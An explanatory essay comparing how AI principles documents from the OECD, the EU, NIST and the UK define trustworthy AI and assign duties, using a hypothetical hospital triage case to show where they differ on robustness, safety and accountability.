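# How AI principles documents define trustworthy AI, and whether they regulate the technology or its use

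## What AI principles documents are and what an obligation can attach to

AI principles documents are texts in which governments, intergovernmental bodies and expert boards set out how people should build and use artificial intelligence (AI). Most have no legal force. Governments agreed on the first international one in 2019, and the phrase "trustworthy AI" has been common in these documents since then, usually with a short list of qualities such as safety, fairness and transparency. A list of qualities doesn't establish who is responsible for achieving them. A hospital, the firm that sold it software and the laboratory that trained the underlying model could all read the same principle and conclude that somebody else should act on it.

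### The kinds of document and their legal force

The usual starting point is the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), an intergovernmental text from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which has 38 mostly wealthy member countries. The OECD's council adopted it in May 2019, drawing on the work of a group of more than 50 experts, and the G20 governments welcomed a set of principles drawn from it a month later. In November 2023 the council revised the definition of an AI system, partly to make clear that the text covers generative AI. In May 2024 it revised the principles themselves, adding language on disinformation, misuse and environmental sustainability. The OECD now counts 47 adherents to the recommendation, including some non-members.

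The High-Level Expert Group on AI, appointed by the European Commission, the EU's executive, published draft ethics guidelines in December 2018, received more than 500 comments and presented the final text in April 2019. The Commission's summary, *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), lists seven requirements for AI systems. In July 2020 the group added a voluntary self-assessment checklist, which the Commission describes as a tool for developers and deployers "who want to implement the key requirements in practice".

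Governments also publish strategies and white papers. In Britain, a white paper is a statement of policy that ministers present to Parliament. In the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), ministers set out five principles and, instead of creating a new AI regulator, asked existing regulators to apply them on a "non-statutory basis". Such a document depends heavily on who is in power, and the government that wrote this one left office in 2024.

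The standard example of a voluntary technical framework is the *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) from NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is the US federal agency for measurement and technical standards. It is a guide to managing risk inside an organisation, under four headings (govern, map, measure, manage). NIST calls it voluntary and "use-case agnostic", meaning that it applies whatever the AI is for. Congress required NIST to produce a framework under a 2020 statute, but nobody else has to follow it. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. On 9 December 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft successor called "SI Risk Management Framework 2.0". "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term with which the US administration is trying to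 replace "artificial intelligence", as gHale (2026) reported in *AI Risk Management Framework Updated*. The draft keeps the core recommendations and remains voluntary.

Treaties and statutes are legally binding. They are not principles documents in the ordinary sense, though they borrow from them. In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened for signature a treaty called the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. Its duties fall on the states that become parties to it. The main statute is the EU's AI Act of 2024, which puts separate duties on companies that supply AI models, companies that supply AI systems and organisations that use those systems.

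The OECD classifies its legal texts by how binding they are, and its categories are also useful for classifying other organizations' texts. A Decision of its council is legally binding on all member countries except those that abstained when it was adopted. An International Agreement is legally binding on its parties. A Recommendation is a political commitment without legal force, which the OECD expects adherents to "do their best" to carry out. The OECD's AI text is a Recommendation, so no court will hear a complaint that a government has neglected it. That government would still have let down the other adherents, and it may be assessed poorly in the periodic reports on implementation that the OECD's digital policy committee must write.

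Wording from a text without legal force can still end up in law. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and traced most of their definitions back to the OECD's work. NIST adapted its definition of an AI system partly from the OECD's. The EU legislature adopted a definition very close to the OECD's in Article 3(1) of the AI Act, and the OECD had revised its own definition with the draft Act in view. Wording that began in a non-binding OECD recommendation now helps determine which products the Act covers.

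### The OECD definitions

The OECD chose to define "AI system" rather than "AI". *What is AI?*, an OECD article explaining the definition, says that an "AI system" is more tangible and easier to use in policy. The boundary of "AI" also keeps moving. For example, most people no longer think of software that reads printed text as AI, even though it runs on textbook AI methods.

The OECD defines an AI system as a "machine-based system" that has explicit or implicit objectives and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". These outputs may be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, and can affect physical or virtual environments. Systems differ in how autonomous they are and how far they adapt after deployment. Before 2023, the definition referred to human-defined objectives. The OECD dropped that condition in its revision, explaining that an objective can be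 implicit in a system's training data, in which case the developer may not know what it is.

Any rule that relies on testing is harder to apply to a system that keeps learning after deployment, because a safety test done before release may provide little information about the version people are using. The OECD observes that assurance would then have to cover every future version, which is much harder than checking a fixed product.

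The life cycle of an AI system covers planning and design, data collection and processing, building a model or adapting an existing one, testing, release for use, operation with monitoring, and retirement. The OECD notes that these phases often repeat and need not come in order. An AI actor is anyone who takes an active part in that life cycle, and a person or organisation that only deploys or operates a system counts as one. Stakeholders are a wider group that includes everyone a system affects. If an employer buys a program to screen CVs, the employer is both an actor and a stakeholder, while a job applicant whose CV is screened is only a stakeholder.

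"AI actor" is therefore a very broad term, covering both the company that trained a model and the office manager who switched it on. When the OECD calls on AI actors to do something, it nearly always adds a phrase such as "according to their respective roles". What each actor is being asked to do depends largely on how one reads that phrase, which the definition doesn't clarify. The OECD acknowledges a similar gap in its definition of an AI system, which it wrote to avoid addressing liability or responsibility, leaving those choices to individual jurisdictions.

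### Models and systems

An AI model is the trained component that turns inputs into outputs, and an AI system is the working product built around it. A chatbot, for example, is a system that includes a language model, the screen the user types into, stored instructions, filters and other software.

The distinction between an AI model and an AI system is clear in general, but the exact boundary is not. Sun and colleagues found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms and 43 of "AI model". They also found that the OECD had changed its account of a model. In 2019 it described a model as a representation of the system's environment. By 2024 it described a model as a core component that makes inferences, in a memorandum that also contains several other descriptions that do not fit together well. Such loose wording does little harm in a recommendation, but in a statute that gives model suppliers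 and system suppliers different duties, it can leave a company unsure which duties it has.

Sun and colleagues propose a definition, limited to AI that runs on neural networks, that counts only the trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the architecture needed to run them as the model. A system is then one or more models, an interface to the outside world and the configuration that joins them. A fine-tuning adapter, a small set of extra trained numbers that changes how an existing model behaves, is therefore part of the model. A system prompt (the standing instructions that an operator gives a model before any user arrives) and a database that the product searches for relevant documents are not. Sun and colleagues accept that some filters will count as models and others won't, because a filter that a developer trained on examples has trained parameters and one that works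 from a list of banned words has none.

This is a proposal, and companies use the terms more loosely. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 and switched to "system cards" with GPT-4. Google DeepMind still used "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro, although the document also covers product-level safety filters.

Courts and regulators have already had to decide which layer of an AI system a complaint is about. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a companion app built on another company's language model, of producing obscene material for profit. The developers argued that the capacity for sexual content was inherent in the model and that their app merely exposed it. The court held them responsible for what they had added, including changes to the system prompt and the way they had configured the safety constraints. In the United States, a settlement with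 Clearview AI, a US facial recognition company, restricted access to its database of faceprints but not the recognition algorithm, which the company could go on selling without the database. Neither outcome depended on a definition of "model". Obscenity law decided the first, and differences in privacy law largely explain the second, as Sun and colleagues concede.

### Three questions to put to any clause

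In its white paper, the UK government described its framework as "focusing on the use of AI rather than the technology itself". For most clauses, the question of whether they regulate the technology or its use has no single answer, because it combines three things that can vary independently: the trigger (the fact that makes the obligation apply), the duty-holder (the person or organisation that has to act) and the content (what the duty-holder has to do).

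Here are four clauses taken apart in that way. The readings of the AI Act follow Sun and colleagues.

| Clause | Trigger | Duty-holder | Content |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OECD transparency principle, on notice | Someone interacts with an AI system | AI actors | Give information that makes the person aware of it |
| EU AI Act, Article 55(1)(b) | A general-purpose AI model carries systemic risk | The model's provider | Assess and mitigate that risk |
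| EU AI Act, Article 25(1)(b) | Someone substantially modifies a high-risk AI system | Whoever modified it | Take on the duties of a provider |
| UK white paper, the duty ministers expected to legislate for later | A regulator's work involves AI | The regulator | Have due regard to the five principles |

Article 55(1)(b) can correctly be described as regulating technology, companies or people's work, depending on which column of the table is considered. Its trigger is a property of a model, so it regulates technology. Its duty-holder is a provider, which in EU law is roughly the developer that puts a model or system on the market. Only a provider can break it, so it also regulates companies. Its content is mostly work for people, since assessing a risk is a procedure that staff carry out. Some of the mitigation also applies to the system around the model rather than to the model itself. For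 example, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models lists measures such as filtering inputs and outputs and opening up access in stages.

A use of AI can also trigger a rule whose content is a test of the technology. For example, a legislature could write a rule that applies only when an employer uses AI in hiring, and that requires the company that trained the model to measure the model's error rates.

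The UK row differs from the others. The white paper is about how businesses use AI, but the only new legal duty ministers had in mind would have fallen on regulators, so a company could not have breached it.

Some principles don't specify who has the obligation. In the European Commission's summary of the expert group's guidelines, humans "need to be aware that they are interacting with an AI system". The content is much the same as in the OECD's notice clause, but the sentence doesn't name anyone who must inform them. The developer could put a label in the product, or the business using it could put up a sign, and each might reasonably expect the other to do it.

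A mismatch between the columns can also leave the original complaint unresolved. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority found that OpenAI had no proper legal basis for using personal data in training, and ordered a temporary halt to ChatGPT in Italy. The complaint was about how OpenAI had trained the model, but the order applied to the service. OpenAI restored the service after adding disclosures and user rights, and was later fined €15 million. According to Sun and colleagues, however, it never disclosed whether it had removed the personal data from what the model had learned. OpenAI supplied both the model and the service, so it was clear which company the order was for. If two companies had been involved, the one that received the order might have been unable to fix the problem.

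### The hospital case

Often two or three companies are involved. Suppose a laboratory trains a general-purpose AI model that can write, summarise, translate and answer questions, and sells access to it. The laboratory has no particular customer in mind and has tested the model on medical work only with a few standard exam questions.

A software firm buys access to the model and adapts it to sort patients in emergency departments by urgency. It fine-tunes the model on past triage records from a few city hospitals, writes a system prompt, connects a database of clinical protocols and builds a screen that shows nurses a ranked list. It sells the result as a finished product.

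A rural hospital buys the product. Its managers decide where in the department to use it, how much training the nurses get and whether a nurse has to check each ranking. A nurse checks the rankings on quiet days, but on busy nights the managers allow the list to be used without a check.

On one of those nights, the system places a woman whose heart attack has unusual symptoms near the bottom of the list, and she waits four hours. The model has always been poor with rare descriptions of symptoms, and the firm's triage records contain few patients like her. A nurse who read her notes would probably have moved her up.

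## What the documents mean by "trustworthy"

The triage product in the hospital case could count as trustworthy under one principles document and untrustworthy under another, because the word has four meanings. The EU's expert group uses it for AI that meets a set of conditions. NIST uses it for AI with certain measurable characteristics, balanced to suit the setting. The OECD and the UK government are mainly interested in whether people trust AI enough to adopt it. The EU's AI Act comes close to equating trustworthy AI with AI whose risks are acceptable.

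### A set of conditions

The European Commission set up its expert group in June 2018 and asked it to write the ethics guidelines and a separate set of policy and investment recommendations, according to *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019).

The group wrote that trustworthy AI has to be lawful, ethical and robust. It called each of these "necessary but not sufficient", in a passage that The IT Law Wiki reproduces. A system that complies with the law and works reliably but manipulates its users is therefore not trustworthy. The group included robustness because AI systems can do harm even when the people behind them mean well. It wrote the guidelines mainly about ethics and robustness, and left lawfulness to existing law.

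To get from those three words to something an engineer could use, the group began with fundamental rights that EU law already protects, such as dignity, freedom and equality. From these it derived four ethical principles, which Mentxaka, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy AI and Democracy*, summarise roughly as follows:

- Respect for human autonomy: AI should leave people free to make their own decisions, under human supervision and without manipulation.
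- Prevention of harm: AI should be secure and robust, with particular care for vulnerable people and for situations where one side has far more power or information.
- Fairness: AI should spread benefits and costs fairly and avoid discrimination, and people should be able to object to automated decisions.
- Explicability: people should be able to find out how a system reached a decision, so that they can challenge it.

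The group then turned the four principles into seven requirements: human agency and oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy and data handling, transparency, fairness and non-discrimination, social and environmental well-being, and accountability. According to the European Commission's summary, technical robustness includes a fallback plan and reproducible results, and accountability includes auditability, which means that somebody can examine the algorithms, data and design process.

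The last step was the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), a self-assessment checklist. The right to individual freedom, for example, supports the principle of respect for human autonomy, which supports the requirement of human agency and oversight. One ALTAI question under that requirement is whether the organisation has a procedure to stop users from relying too heavily on the system. The managers of the rural hospital would have had to answer no, since they let nurses use the ranked list unchecked on busy nights.

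These steps are not logical deductions. A right to dignity does not entail a fallback plan, and another group could have started from the same rights and ended with five requirements or nine. But the derivation gives each requirement a reason, which is useful when a company complains that one of them is pointless.

Before the group finalised the checklist, organisations tested a draft between 26 June and 1 December 2019 and commented on it through an open survey, in-depth interviews and an online forum. The final version is still a self-assessment, so firms don't have to report poor results to anyone else.

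### Characteristics that somebody can measure

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its risk management framework, lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system. Such a system is valid and reliable (it does its intended job and keeps doing it); safe; secure and resilient; protective of privacy; fair, with harmful bias managed; explainable and interpretable; and accountable and transparent. NIST treats validity and reliability as the base, because a system that doesn't work can't be trustworthy whatever its other merits. Accountability and transparency relate to all the other characteristics.

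NIST took several of its definitions from ISO/IEC TS 5723, a vocabulary that the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published in 2022. A product is reliable if it does what its users require "without failure" over a set period and in set conditions. Accuracy is how close a result is to the true value, or to the value accepted as true. Robustness is a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". A tester can measure all three. For the triage product, accuracy could be measured by how often the ranking matches the judgement of experienced clinicians, and robustness by how much that rate falls when the patients come from a rural hospital instead of a city one.

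The ISO/IEC vocabulary also defines trustworthiness itself, as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way. It adds that the relevant characteristics depend on the sector, product and technology. "Verifiable" is a demanding requirement, because somebody must be able to check the supplier's assurances. "Stakeholders' expectations" is much looser. The software firm may expect its product to do as well as the average triage nurse, the hospital may expect it to get the department through a busy night, and the patient expects not to wait four hours with a heart attack. The product could verifiably meet the firm's expectation and fail the patient's. The definition also sets no minimum standard, so bad software could satisfy it if the public came to expect bad software.

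NIST expects its seven characteristics to conflict with one another. A more accurate model may be harder to interpret, and making a system interpretable may compromise privacy. When data are sparse, techniques that protect privacy can reduce accuracy, which can then make the system less fair. In the hospital case, the software firm has few records of patients with unusual symptoms, and those records identify people most easily. If the firm blurred or deleted them to protect privacy, the product would handle those patients even worse than it already does.

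Measurement can show that two characteristics conflict and by how much. NIST says that how to resolve the conflict depends on the values at stake in the setting, and that people have to choose both the metrics and the thresholds. It asks them to make these choices openly and be able to justify them. So even if the characteristics can be measured, calling a system "trustworthy" is still a judgement.

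Combining the measurements is also difficult. NIST writes that trustworthiness "is only as strong as its weakest characteristics", but accepts that the seven characteristics rarely all apply in one setting. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, uses a single overall measure instead. In Ferrario's account, every AI system has a "trustworthiness profile", the set of requirements that determine whether it is functioning properly for its intended use, and a "trustworthiness level", which combines its performance on all those requirements into one signal that people can follow over time.

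The choice of formula can greatly change the trustworthiness score. Suppose a triage product scores 0.9 for accuracy, 0.9 for privacy and 0.3 for fairness. On NIST's weakest-link view, its trustworthiness is 0.3. Ferrario allows for different formulas, and a simple average would give 0.7. A hospital that saw only the 0.7 wouldn't learn that the product works badly for some of its patients.

Both approaches make trustworthiness depend on context, and the idea has spread in Europe too. *Building Trustworthy AI in Complex Socio-Technical Systems*, a September 2026 policy brief from the EU-funded research project THEMIS 5.0, recommends context-specific definitions of trustworthiness. The drawback is that two products called trustworthy may have met quite different standards.

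NIST's draft successor framework addresses trustworthiness through the same four functions and 72 subcategories, gHale reports, and organisations already using version 1.0 won't need to change much. The draft covers generative AI and agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence) in more depth, and it clarifies the roles of organisations in managing risk. NIST is taking comments until 8 February 2027. In April 2026 it also posted a concept note with "Trustworthy AI" in the title on the home page of its *AI Risk Management Framework*. The note proposes a version of the guidance for operators of critical infrastructure.

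### A condition for adoption

The OECD doesn't define "trustworthy" in its recommendation, although the word is in the headings of both main sections. The five terms it defines are AI system, AI system lifecycle, AI actors, AI knowledge and stakeholders. In the first principle, the OECD urges stakeholders to "proactively engage in responsible stewardship of trustworthy AI". Taken literally, this is advice to look after AI that is already trustworthy, and it includes no test for deciding which AI that is.

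Judging from the rest of the text, trustworthy AI is presumably AI that satisfies the OECD's five principles, which concern inclusive growth and well-being; human rights, democratic values and the rule of law; explainability and transparency; safety, security and robustness; and accountability. The OECD describes these as complementary and wants its adherents to consider them as a whole. This does not settle what to do when two of them conflict, a problem NIST discusses at length.

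The OECD is more explicit about what trustworthiness is for. In the preamble it calls the trustworthiness of AI systems "a key factor for the diffusion and adoption of AI", and it hopes to turn trustworthiness "into a competitive parameter in the global marketplace". When it formed an expert group in 2018, the aim was already to work out principles that would "foster trust in and adoption of AI". The UK government reasoned similarly in its 2023 white paper. It called trust a critical driver of adoption and argued that people who don't trust AI will be reluctant to use it, which will reduce demand and hold back innovation.

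This reasoning confuses trust with trustworthiness. Trust is an attitude that people have. A system is trustworthy if people are right to trust it, or, as Kennedy-Mayo and Gord (2024) put it in *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024*, if it deserves the trust of its stakeholders. Adoption depends on trust, which a company can raise by improving its product or by running a good advertising campaign, and the sales figures may look the same either way. In the rural hospital, the managers' trust in the product was part of what went wrong.

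Neither government body recommends winning trust by advertising, and the OECD's principles set a much higher standard than popularity. But trustworthiness can only become a "competitive parameter" if buyers can tell which products have it. The rural hospital can't choose the safer of two triage products unless somebody tests both on patients with unusual symptoms and publishes the results. The OECD's argument about markets depends on the verifiability in the ISO/IEC definition, but its recommendation doesn't set up any procedure for verification.

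### Acceptable risk

The EU legislature had the expert group's guidelines available when it wrote the AI Act. Ferrario notes that the Act's opening recital, part of its explanatory preamble, gives the uptake of "trustworthy" AI as an aim, along with protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. The Act's list of definitions doesn't include the word "trustworthy". *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) describes the four tiers of risk into which the Act sorts AI. The Act bans practices with unacceptable risk, such as social scoring, and places heavy duties on high-risk systems, such as those used for emergency triage. Limited-risk systems, such as chatbots, carry disclosure duties, and minimal-risk systems, such as spam filters, carry few duties or none.

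The Act's tiers change who has to think about trustworthiness. Under the expert group's guidelines, a spam filter is trustworthy only if it meets all seven requirements, including fairness and accountability. Under the Act, the company that sells the filter has to show almost nothing, because the legislature decided that even an unfair spam filter would do too little harm to justify the paperwork.

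The duties for high-risk systems that Irigoyen and colleagues list closely follow several of the expert group's headings. Human oversight, transparency and data governance appear in almost the same words, and technical robustness becomes "accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". Accountability becomes the administrative duties of technical documentation, record keeping and quality management. Fairness has no heading of its own, but providers must examine their data for bias (Article 10). The binding duties for these systems largely omit societal and environmental well-being, though the legislature encourages voluntary codes of conduct on environmental sustainability (Article 95).

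The legislature also added a duty, absent from the guidelines, to run a risk management system throughout the life cycle. Article 3 defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Article 9 requires the provider to identify risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, and reduce them until it judges the remaining "residual risk" acceptable. The provider is therefore the first to judge whether a high-risk system is safe enough to sell, and for most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, it also assesses whether its system complies.

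### The same qualities under different headings

The documents list many of the same qualities but group them differently. The table shows where each quality appears in four of the documents. It uses the headings from the European Commission's summary of the expert group's guidelines and from the OECD text as revised in 2024.

| Quality | EU expert group | OECD | NIST | UK white paper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
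| Robustness | Technical robustness and safety | Robustness, security and safety | Valid and reliable | Safety, security and robustness |
| Safety | Technical robustness and safety | Robustness, security and safety | Safe | Safety, security and robustness |
| Security | Technical robustness and safety | Robustness, security and safety | Secure and resilient | Safety, security and robustness |
| Explainability | Transparency | Transparency and explainability | Explainable and interpretable | Appropriate transparency and explainability |
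| Privacy | Privacy and data governance | Rule of law, human rights and democratic values | Privacy-enhanced | No heading |
| Fairness | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Rule of law, human rights and democratic values | Fair, with harmful bias managed | Fairness |
| Human oversight | Human agency and oversight | Rule of law, human rights and democratic values | No heading | No heading |
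| Means of challenging an output | Accountability | Transparency and explainability | Accountable and transparent | Contestability and redress |
| Environment | Societal and environmental well-being | Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | No heading | No heading |

NIST is the only one of the four to separate robustness from safety. A company that follows NIST could report that its triage product is robust, because it performs at the same level in every hospital, but unsafe, because that level endangers patients. A joint heading would make it easier for a company to present one finding as if it covered both. NIST's separation isn't complete, since it also asks robust systems to limit harm to people in unexpected settings. The EU expert group also uses "robust" in two senses. Robustness is one of its three components of trustworthy AI, where it covers the social environment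 as well as the technology, and it shares a single technical requirement with safety.

NIST distinguishes transparency from related concepts more finely than the other documents do. It says transparency concerns what happened in the system, explainability how the system reached a decision, and interpretability why it reached that decision and what the output means to the user. A log of every ranking would give the rural hospital some transparency, but a nurse who wanted to know why the woman was near the bottom of the list would need interpretability.

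Nearly every document puts the means of challenging an output under a different heading. The OECD treats it mainly as a matter of information, and says AI actors should tell people enough to let them contest a result. The Commission's summary of the expert group's requirements calls for accessible redress. If a system rejects someone, telling her exactly why gives her what the OECD's transparency principle promises, but the expert group also wanted her to have somewhere to complain.

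Kennedy-Mayo and Gord compared the lists from the expert group, the OECD and NIST and found that they converge on nine characteristics: accountability, explainability, fairness, privacy, reliability, robustness, safety, security and transparency. The OECD doesn't mention reliability, but Kennedy-Mayo and Gord inferred it from the OECD's principle on robustness. Their table also leaves out human oversight and social and environmental well-being, where the three lists differ most. The lists do converge on the characteristics in the table, which are mostly ones an engineer can work on.

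They then propose adding a trustworthiness section to model cards, the documents that developers publish to describe a model. Model cards are useful for test results, but the principles documents mostly treat trustworthiness as a property of AI systems rather than models. NIST calls all seven characteristics "socio-technical" attributes of a system, which depend partly on the behaviour of the people who build and use it. Even an honest and complete model card from the laboratory in the hospital case couldn't show whether a nurse would check the list, because that depended on a hospital the laboratory had never heard of.

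### Counts of shared principles

The best-known count of principles across AI ethics documents is *The Global Landscape of AI Ethics Guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019). It sorted the contents of 84 documents into eleven principles. None of the eleven appeared in every document, but five appeared in more than half: transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence (avoiding harm), responsibility, and privacy. Trust, another of the eleven, appeared in only 28. *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld et al., 2020) compared 36 prominent documents and found eight themes. All 36 mentioned fairness and non-discrimination, and 35 mentioned privacy.

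A later, larger review, *Worldwide AI Ethics* by Nicholas Kluge Corrêa and colleagues (2023), covered 200 documents and 17 principles. Transparency was again the most common principle, and trustworthiness shared a single category with reliability, safety and security. Kennedy-Mayo and Gord report that another 2023 review, by Vainio-Pekka and colleagues, identified seven principles, including trust.

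These studies disagree about what trustworthiness is. The EU expert group treats fairness and privacy as parts of it. Jobin's count lists trust as one item beside fairness and privacy, and Corrêa's treats trustworthiness as more or less a synonym for reliability. A count that puts the word under one heading can't show how many documents use it to mean something else.

The numbers also overstate agreement. Jobin and colleagues found that documents with the same principle interpreted it differently and differed on who should act on it. The documents aren't independent, either. The G20 governments drew their principles from the OECD's, so including both means counting one negotiation twice. The large counts are good evidence that a common vocabulary had formed by about 2020, but much weaker evidence that governments and companies would make the same decision about a particular system.

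### Whether a machine can be trustworthy

Some philosophers and computer scientists think that the phrase "trustworthy AI" is a mistake. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who was himself a member of the EU expert group, attacked it in a newspaper article when the guidelines came out, *Ethics Washing Made in Europe* (2019). Only people can be trustworthy, he argued, and "trustworthy AI" is a marketing story that industry invented. An untrustworthy company or government that gets hold of robust AI will simply be more effective at behaving badly. (The charge in his title, that the guidelines were a way of avoiding regulation, is a separate one.)

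The computer scientist Joanna Bryson had made a related argument in *No One Should Trust AI* (2018). In her view, trust is a relationship between peers, and software is a product, not a peer. The companies that design it could do so in a way that lets others inspect it. If regulators hold those companies to account, nobody needs to trust the software, and telling people to trust it draws attention away from the companies.

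Mark Ryan's *In AI We Trust* (2020) gives the most systematic version, distinguishing three accounts of trust. On the affective account, I trust you because I believe you have goodwill towards me. On the normative account, I trust you because I think you ought to do what you've undertaken to do, and I can hold you responsible if you don't. AI has no goodwill and can't bear responsibility, so it can't be an object of trust on either account. On the rational account, I trust you if I predict from your record that you'll do what I need. AI can meet that standard, but so can a bridge, and Ryan says this is reliance, not trust. If a bridge collapsed, someone might feel betrayed by the engineers, but it would be strange to feel betrayed by the bridge.

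The expert group anticipated some of this. In the glossary of its guidelines, it conceded that people don't usually ascribe trust to machines and explained that it also meant trust in the people and processes behind an AI system throughout its life cycle. On that reading, "trustworthy AI" is shorthand, much as calling a newspaper trustworthy is a way of describing its editors and reporters.

Ferrario replies differently, keeping the system itself as the thing that is trustworthy but using a less demanding definition of trust. He builds on the philosopher Katherine Hawley, for whom trusting someone to do something means believing that she has a commitment to do it and relying on her to meet it. These commitments needn't be moral. Ferrario treats an AI system's accuracy, fairness safeguards, explainability and so on as commitments, each written down in documentation he calls a "contract". A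 system is worthy of trust if it upholds them in its intended use. This is more than Ryan's reliance, because it compares the system with an explicit commitment as well as its past behaviour.

It isn't clear that this reply shows the machine itself to be trustworthy. The provider writes the contract, so if the triage product falls short of its documented accuracy, the natural complaint is that the provider broke its word, which is close to Bryson and Ryan's point. Applied strictly, Hawley's account seems to be about the trustworthiness of the provider rather than the machine.

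Reading the phrase as shorthand probably settles the dispute over vocabulary. The worry about responsibility is harder to dismiss, and the texts contain evidence for it. Like the clause on telling people that they are dealing with an AI system, all seven entries in the European Commission's summary leave out who has to act. Most of the OECD's principles include this, beginning with "AI actors should" or "Stakeholders should", but the one on safety begins with "AI systems should be robust, secure and safe".

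### Whether acceptable risk is enough

Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt (2024) object to the fourth meaning in *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence and the European Union AI Act*, arguing that the EU has conflated trustworthiness with the acceptability of risk. The EU wants citizens to trust AI so that they will use it. It has experts and providers decide which risks are acceptable, and expects trust to follow. Laux and colleagues reviewed research on trust in institutions and on AI in the public sector, and concluded that the EU's idea of trust is too simple for this to work reliably. People's trust also depends on who is using the system and what they think of that institution, so they may distrust a system that deserves trust or trust one that doesn't.

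Acceptable risk and trustworthiness can differ, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose nurses misclassify 20 urgent patients in every 1,000 when working alone, and 10 when they use the triage product. A regulator could reasonably call the remaining risk acceptable. But suppose also that 8 of those 10 are women whose heart attacks have unusual symptoms, and that nurses alone would have misclassified only 4 such women. These women would have good reason not to trust the product, because it is worse for them despite being better on average.

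Ferrario describes an illustrative case with a similar gap. A company supplies a triage system to an emergency department and retrains it nightly for about a month during an outbreak of respiratory disease, while the hospital's engineers make further changes. The system's accuracy stays stable, and the company insists it is the same system. Many clinicians think it has become a different system that needs a full reassessment, and some say they no longer trust it. They would be wrong if only accuracy mattered, but Ferrario thinks they have a point because the changes included new fairness constraints and an explanation module, which altered the commitments the hospital had originally judged the system against.

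A defender of the Act could reasonably reply to Laux and colleagues that a legislature cannot and should not order people to trust something, but it can order companies to reduce risk. EU law on machinery and medical devices has long relied on judgements about risk. For high-risk systems, the Act also requires human oversight and information for users, which help people decide for themselves whether to rely on a system. On this view, the recital about trustworthy AI expresses a hope, and companies' legal duties would be the same without it.

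That answer works well for harms such as injury, where comparing probabilities makes sense. It works less well for fundamental rights, which the expert group started from and which the Act also sets out to protect. People normally think of a right as something they can insist on even when overriding it would bring a larger total benefit. Once a provider has to express a violation of privacy or equality as a probability multiplied by a severity, it can weigh that violation against other things and judge the remaining risk acceptable. The women in the invented example might well have a complaint of discrimination, which a risk assessment based only on the total of 10 in 1,000 would not reveal.

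## What the documents require for robustness, safety and accountability

The documents use nearly identical headings but define the requirements differently, so whether the triage product failed the women with unusual symptoms depends on which document a regulator applies. NIST's definition of safety covers only conditions defined in advance, while the OECD's also covers foreseeable misuse. Accountability varies more, because it can mean answering for what happened, keeping records, managing risk or giving redress to the person harmed.

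### The conditions in which AI has to be safe

Under OECD principle 1.4, AI systems should function appropriately and pose no "unreasonable" safety or security risks in "normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, or other adverse conditions". For the triage product, normal use is a nurse checking the list on a quiet day. An adverse condition might be a network failure that cuts off the database of clinical protocols.

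NIST took its definition of "safe" from the ISO/IEC vocabulary. A safe system does not, "under defined conditions", lead to a state that endangers human life, health, property or the environment. The seller will often define those conditions. The software firm could specify emergency departments where a nurse checks every ranking. The product might well be safe under those conditions, but a night when nobody checked would fall outside them. The firm would find it harder to exclude that night under the OECD's wording, which covers foreseeable misuse, because anyone who sells software to emergency departments can foresee that they'll get busy and that staff will skip a step. Kennedy-Mayo and Gord summarise safety in both documents as not endangering people "under expected conditions". That describes NIST's definition fairly but omits misuse and adverse conditions, which are the most demanding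 part of the OECD's.

NIST's definition of safety is stricter in another respect, because it makes no allowance for reasonable risk. Read literally, it means no triage system is safe, since even the best will sometimes rank a very sick patient too low. In practice, NIST does allow some risk, because it lets each organisation decide how much to tolerate.

The EU's expert group was more specific about technical robustness, asking for resilience to attack, a fallback plan, accuracy, and reliability with reproducible results. Its guidelines' examples of a fallback are switching from a statistical method to fixed rules and asking a human operator before continuing. If a system can't avoid occasional errors, the group also wanted it to indicate how likely they are. This requirement would probably have helped the woman in the hospital case more than any other safety clause, because a product that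 detected an unfamiliar description could have sent her notes to a nurse instead of ranking them. But it depends on the system being able to detect when it is likely to be wrong, and AI models often give wrong answers with high confidence.

Reproducibility means that a system behaves the same way when someone repeats a test under the same conditions. Products built on language models can easily fail to do this, since many models choose words partly at random and the laboratory may update the model without telling its customers. The software firm could reduce the randomness and pay for access to a fixed version. Otherwise, an investigator who feeds the woman's notes back into the product may get a different ranking and learn very little about the original one.

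UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, used the strongest language. Its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which its 193 member states adopted, clearly distinguishes unwanted harms ("safety risks") from vulnerabilities to attack ("security risks") and calls for preventing and eliminating both. Nobody can eliminate unwanted harm from emergency triage, with or without AI, so a hospital that wanted to follow the clause would still have to guess how much harm UNESCO would tolerate.

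### Errors, attacks and the EU's Article 15

The OECD's principle covers attacks with little more than the word "secure". NIST gives more detail and separates security from resilience. A secure system keeps its data confidential, intact and available by preventing unauthorised access. A resilient one withstands unexpected events or changes in its environment, and if it has to fail, it does so "safely and gracefully". The triage product would be resilient if, when the network went down, it showed nurses an unranked list with a warning instead of continuing to display an old ranking.

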